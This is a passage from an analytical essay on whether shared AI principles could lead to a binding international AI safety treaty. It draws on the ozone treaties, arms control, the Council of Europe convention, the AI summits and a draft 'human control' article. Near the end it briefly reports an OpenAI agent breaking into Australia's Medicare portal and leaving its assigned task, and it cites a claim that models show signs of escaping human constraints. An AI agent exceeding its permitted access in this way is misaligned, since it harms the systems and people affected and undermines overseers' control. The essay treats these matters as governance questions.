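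The difference in legal form is more important. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it. A declaration creates neither duty. A government therefore breaks a rule if it fails to report on a recommendation, though it may report that it has done almost nothing.

UNESCO has also followed up on AI with more practical tools than it first offered for bioethics. It published one method for assessing ethical impact and another for assessing whether a country is ready to govern AI. Dozens of countries have begun or completed the readiness assessment, which examines their laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure and ends with recommendations. For example, a ministry that learns it has nobody qualified to test the software it buys can use the report to ask for staff.

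UNESCO's AI readiness assessments are still closer to its help for bioethics committees than to the FDA's control over drug approval. An assessment can show that a country lacks a law without judging whether a particular AI system treated someone unfairly, and no UNESCO body can order a government to act on the result. To avoid repeating the weak evaluation of the bioethics work, UNESCO would have to check a few years later which recommendations had led to laws, budgets or decisions about real systems.

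UNESCO's reach is uncertain as well. The United States was not a member when member states adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. After that, it will not have to report to UNESCO on what it has done to implement the Recommendation, while China still will.

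## What agreement on principles predicts for a binding safety agreement

Some governments, researchers and AI companies now want an international agreement on the most powerful AI systems. No treaty in force limits how anyone builds or runs them. Shared principles could be the first step towards such a treaty, as the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was for the human rights covenants, or governments might agree on principles and go no further, as they did on cloning. Earlier treaties and the first attempts to negotiate about AI help in judging which is more likely.

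### Three ways in which a text can harden

People often speak of "hard" and "soft" law as two ends of one scale. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, used three scales. The first is legal force, or whether a text legally binds the states that accept it. The second is precision, or how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. The third is delegation, the authority that states give to a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. (Abbott and colleagues call the first scale "obligation", but in their sense the duty need not be specific.)

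A text can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone other than the governments that joined it.

| Text | Legal force | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
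| Vienna ozone convention, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| OECD AI principles | Low | Low | Low |
| Council of Europe AI convention, once in force | High | Low | Low |
| EU AI Act | High | Mixed | High |

Abbott and colleagues rated the first four texts. The last three ratings apply their scales to AI.

They deliberately left compliance out of the definition so that researchers could ask whether harder law changes what states do. They also didn't assume that harder law is better. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in a companion article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, that governments often prefer softer forms, which have advantages of their own. But an agreement meant to stop a dangerous training run would need precision as well as legal force, because a developer can't obey a limit that nobody has specified.

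### When perfect compliance proves little

States keep most of their treaties, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. Some scholars concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They argue that most violations come from ambiguous wording, a lack of staff or money, or changed circumstances, so governments should respond with consultation and technical help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that hasn't cut them. Both orchestras make similarly few, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestra now plays easier pieces.

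Governments also seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only show that their treaties require little. Compliance rates don't measure what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

They illustrated the problem with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so each country has to believe that the other would retaliate by raising its tariffs again. In the example, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Those figures depend on the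 assumptions, but the general result is that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

Arms control fits this fairly well. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it was. The second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The great powers' Washington naval treaty of the early 1920s was much more ambitious, and its parties cheated. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. In trade, governments that accepted stricter rules in the 1990s also gave up their power to veto rulings against themselves.

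Some treaties around the end of the Cold War were exceptions, eliminating whole classes of missile without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues doubt that these cuts were as deep as they look, since the Soviet Union was about to collapse. But their doubt also shows a weakness in their measure. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a critic can always say it would have behaved well anyway.

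Still, it is right to ask how deep an AI agreement is, and a good question is which project somebody would have to cancel because of it. The promise that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, to keep a human "involved" in military decisions, was very shallow by this measure.

### Why the ozone treaty hardened in two years

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer. They promised "appropriate measures" but no cuts in any chemical. In September 1987, in Montreal, they agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs, gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, and then to halve it by the end of the century. By the scales above, their commitments went from low to high precision in thirty months.

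Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. They had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, but the finding alarmed people, and no government could treat it as another country's problem. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. It had reason to expect it could sell substitutes, and a global rule would bind its competitors too.

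The drafters also chose to limit something that officials could measure. The protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Two governments that disagreed about what people owe to nature could still calculate the same figure. Countries that stayed out faced restrictions on trade in CFCs with those that joined, while poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. A two-thirds vote of the parties could later tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covered, without every parliament having to ratify a new treaty. UNESCO's negotiators, by contrast, removed the revision clauses from their bioethics declaration.

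The ozone case may make treaties look more effective than they are, though. Downs and colleagues cite economists who thought that the protocol mostly codified reductions that polluters were ready to make anyway, and they add that most of the emission cuts came before ratification. This criticism is more persuasive about the first limits than about the near-total phase-out that governments agreed on later. But if the first step was easy because it was cheap, governments can't count on taking an expensive one as quickly.

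AI has some of the same advantages. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, and computing operations can be counted. But a refrigerator company could switch gases and sell just as many refrigerators, while a developer that gives up a more powerful model has no harmless substitute to sell. Also, no country expected CFCs to give it a military lead.

### What negotiators removed from the Council of Europe's AI convention

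The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first binding treaty on the subject and the closest equivalent to a Vienna Convention for AI. Its negotiators included the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. The final text, adopted in May 2024, lists principles familiar from earlier guidelines, including dignity, non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and accountability.

The principles survived the negotiations better than the duties. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts with the final text:

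| Earlier drafts | Final text |
|---|---|
| The rules cover public and private organisations alike | The rules cover public authorities and companies acting for them; states must "address" the risks from other companies |
| People have a right to human review | No specific right to human review |
| People have a right to know that they are dealing with AI | A duty on states concerning notice, but no individual right |
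| Different levels of risk, with bans on systems whose risk is unacceptable | No levels; states can decide on bans themselves |
| Public bodies must consider whether using AI is necessary and proportionate | No such specific requirement |

Stoyanova could not document why each change happened, because the Council of Europe keeps governments' positions confidential. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) gives some of the reasons, based on interviews. Negotiators had to choose between a demanding treaty and one that many countries would join. The European Commission and many EU governments preferred more members, partly because the AI Act would bind European companies whatever the convention required. American officials, who had no comparable federal law, said they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI.

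The sharpest dispute was over private companies. The Commission wanted the convention to cover them unless a state opted out, while the United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. Under the compromise, every state must address the risks that companies create, but it can choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" (European Commission, 2025). According to the convention's explanatory report, these can include voluntary measures. A government could therefore cite a code of conduct that its companies wrote themselves as one of its measures.

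PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called this approach "a significant loophole". The companies seem to have seen little to fear, since Hoxtell reports that their attendance at the plenary sessions dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft stopped regulating them directly.

It was American officials who wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that China could not join while exempting its security services. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had just insisted on excluding it from the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty. The final text exempts national security, on the understanding that states will still respect international law. EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) lists this exemption among the convention's main flaws.

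Stoyanova offers a reasonable defence of the result, arguing that an abstract treaty doesn't necessarily impose weaker duties than a detailed law. For example, companies can use exceptions to escape the AI Act's "high-risk" category, while the convention's principles apply to every AI system within its scope. The European Court of Human Rights might also use those principles to interpret older rights. That could make the convention important in Europe, though it wouldn't help with a dispute between the United States and China.

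In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not one. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's duties to private companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". If Norway and Ukraine ratify, all three will be parties to the same treaty despite these different approaches.

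Even then, the convention would do little about the most powerful models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that signing it gives countries no duty specific to general-purpose models.

The disputes Hoxtell describes were mostly about who would owe the duties and which activities would be exempt. A comparison of principles doesn't cover either question. The published record doesn't suggest that governments disagreed about the meaning of "fairness" or "dignity". Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* calls the split "a relatively small schism" among like-minded democracies, but predicts that the compromises will dampen hopes for later treaties.

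### Four summits and a UN dialogue

The AI summits that began in 2023 had wider membership and no legal force. Their declarations did not become steadily more precise.

| Summit | Who signed the governments' text | How it treated danger |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including from loss of control |
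| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China did not | Named specific dangers, such as models that "evade human oversight", and proposed work on thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; the United States and Britain refused | Listed "safe" among several qualities that AI should have |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Made secure and trusted AI one of seven themes, with voluntary commitments |

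The Seoul text came closest to an obligation and was the one China declined to sign. The Paris and New Delhi texts focused less on catastrophe and received more signatures. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, but their theory isn't the only explanation. Each host set its own agenda, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

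In Seoul, companies went further than governments. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits they had set (Siddiqui et al.). Sixteen months later, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. The pledge may not have caused the law, but this case shows that a voluntary promise can quickly become a legal requirement where a legislature has authority over the companies that made it.

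The UN's process includes nearly every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform it. The first dialogue was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and the dialogue is for exchanging views rather than negotiating a treaty. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel could still be useful, since AI negotiators, like ozone negotiators before them, need scientists whom rival governments will believe.

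### "AI must remain under human control" as a treaty article

Almost every government accepts this sentence, so it makes a good test of how much drafting would remain. An article that a state could actually break might begin like this:

> Each party shall ensure that anyone who trains an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations can stop every running copy within ten minutes. The developer shall test this every three months and report any failure within 72 hours. An international inspectorate shall judge compliance.

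The deadlines are invented. The threshold is the one in SB 53 and in President Biden's rescinded order. Existing rules would supply some of the rest:

| Part of the article | United States | EU | China | Still blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | In California, frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models | Mainly providers of services to the public | Armed forces and intelligence agencies |
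| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Launch of a service that could influence opinion | A shared threshold, and a way to update it |
| Conduct | Following the developer's own safety framework | Assessing and reducing serious risks, including loss of control under a voluntary code | Circuit breakers and human final decisions, as recommendations | How quickly a system must stop, and which copies |
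| Evidence | Summaries of risk assessments for the state | Documents and incident reports for the AI Office | Filings with the internet regulator | What one government would show another |
| Judge | California's Attorney General and courts | The European Commission and EU courts | The internet regulator and courts | Anyone with authority over all three |

National rules partially cover the first three parts, although the American column describes one state rather than the whole country. The rules contain almost nothing that one government could use to check another.

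The draft also fails when applied to a real case. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, but it didn't record the breach until weeks later. A company could therefore pass every test of its stop button and still have no useful control. The article would also need to require companies to monitor agents closely enough to notice, within a set time, when one leaves its assigned task.

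The words "every running copy" would in effect forbid anyone to release a model above the threshold for download, because developers can't control downloaded copies. Chinese developers make the best open models, with official encouragement, so Chinese negotiators would probably ask to limit the duty to copies on the developer's own servers. American negotiators might agree, since some American companies also release open models, but then the article would not cover a dangerous model that anyone could run at home.

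These disagreements are about conduct, and each side could cite human control to defend its position. The drafters would have to settle them one by one, and a few of the answers would place a heavy burden on someone.

### How quickly a cheat must be caught

Verification means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. For ozone, this can be done partly by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that a banned CFC was entering the atmosphere faster than it should have been. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air measurements can't expose a secret AI training run in the same way, because it releases no gas that a distant monitoring station could detect.

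Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes a lot of equipment. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years, so a developer might use 30,000 chips to finish in about three months. Satellites can spot a building that large, and officials can estimate its power supply and try to count the chips delivered to it. But they can't tell from this whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need records from inside the building, which could expose trade secrets or military work. A developer could also spread the work over several smaller sites, and better training methods may let it build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

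The delay before detection matters as much as the chance of it. In a simplified version of the reasoning that Downs and colleagues use, a cheat gains *g* every month until the other side notices after *d* months. From then on it loses *L* every month, because the agreement has collapsed or the other side has imposed sanctions. If each month matters to the cheat 95% as much as the month before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

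*L*/*g* > 1/0.95^*d* − 1

If the other side notices after one month, the later monthly loss has to be only about 5% of the monthly gain. If it notices after a year, the loss has to be 85% of the gain, and after two years, more than 240%. Faster detection can therefore make up for weaker punishment, which is useful between rivals who can't easily punish each other. The formula assumes that the loser can still retaliate. If a few months of secret work produced a decisive military lead, no later penalty would deter it.

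Detecting a violation doesn't help if nobody responds to it. Downs and colleagues recall the question in the title of strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty, and domestic politics hindered a response to those it knew about. An AI agreement would therefore need both inspections and a planned response to a failed one, such as suspending chip sales.

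### Current proposals and signals

Recent American proposals use little ethical language. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Developing the means of control before settling the terms of a treaty makes sense if governments won't agree to terms they can't verify.

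Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined national legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" in November 2026. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testers and resident evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An inspector could check a 90-day wait, but only after someone defined "much stronger". Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulated. That motive is possible, since large companies can absorb such rules more easily than small ones, but it doesn't determine whether the rules would work.

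Chinese officials have meanwhile become more explicit about the dangers of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In July 2026, for example, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Three years earlier, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which is similar to the draft article above.

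MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development and set out to find encouraging statements, so its selection can't show how typical they are or what China would give up. Several of the statements also call for rules under the UN, where China has many friends and the United States is reluctant. But some of the evidence comes from sources not written mainly for foreigners. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials who read *Qiushi* for guidance could take the essay as permission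 to work on the problem.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternatives to a single grand treaty: reinterpreting existing rules to cover AI and adding to them. Governments added to existing rules in 2015, when they amended a 1968 road traffic convention to deal with automated vehicles. They might amend agreements on nuclear command or cyberattacks in the same way, which would at least let them start from definitions that officials already use.

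### Shared fear or shared vocabulary

One view is that rivals need a shared fear and a way to check on each other to reach a binding agreement, but don't need shared ethics. The Cold War is the best evidence for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion, elections and most of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but they limited their missiles and, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, worked together to prevent accidental nuclear explosions. The ozone treaties also support this view, because governments had to agree on chemistry and trade but not on environmental ethics.

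A government that fears powerful AI may want to slow everyone down, or it may want to build it before its rival, so fear alone is not enough to produce a binding agreement. Wide agreement that something is wrong doesn't guarantee a treaty either, as the failed UN talks on cloning showed. AI negotiators could likewise fail to reach an agreement on runaway systems if they add fairness or political content to it.

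The opposing view, that governments can't write a treaty until they share a vocabulary, has some support. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted "heavy" missiles without agreeing on how large a heavy missile was. The Soviet Union then deployed one considerably bigger than American negotiators had meant to allow, and could say it had broken no rule. The Washington naval treaty likewise left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined. The White House's use of "super intelligence" for all AI could cause the same kind of problem.

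But the missing words in those cases were technical. The parties could measure a missile without sharing a theory of justice, and more declarations on fairness would not have helped them. The AI principles are of some use, since "human control" at least points negotiators to the right subject, and the meetings that produced the principles gave officials practice in talking to each other. On the evidence so far, this makes a general convention fairly likely, but it is little help in predicting whether governments would accept inspectors or cancel a project.

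The United States and China could learn more from comparing their judgments of the Medicare breach than from another declaration. Each could separately write down whether OpenAI had lost control of its agent, if so at what hour, and whom it should have told by when.
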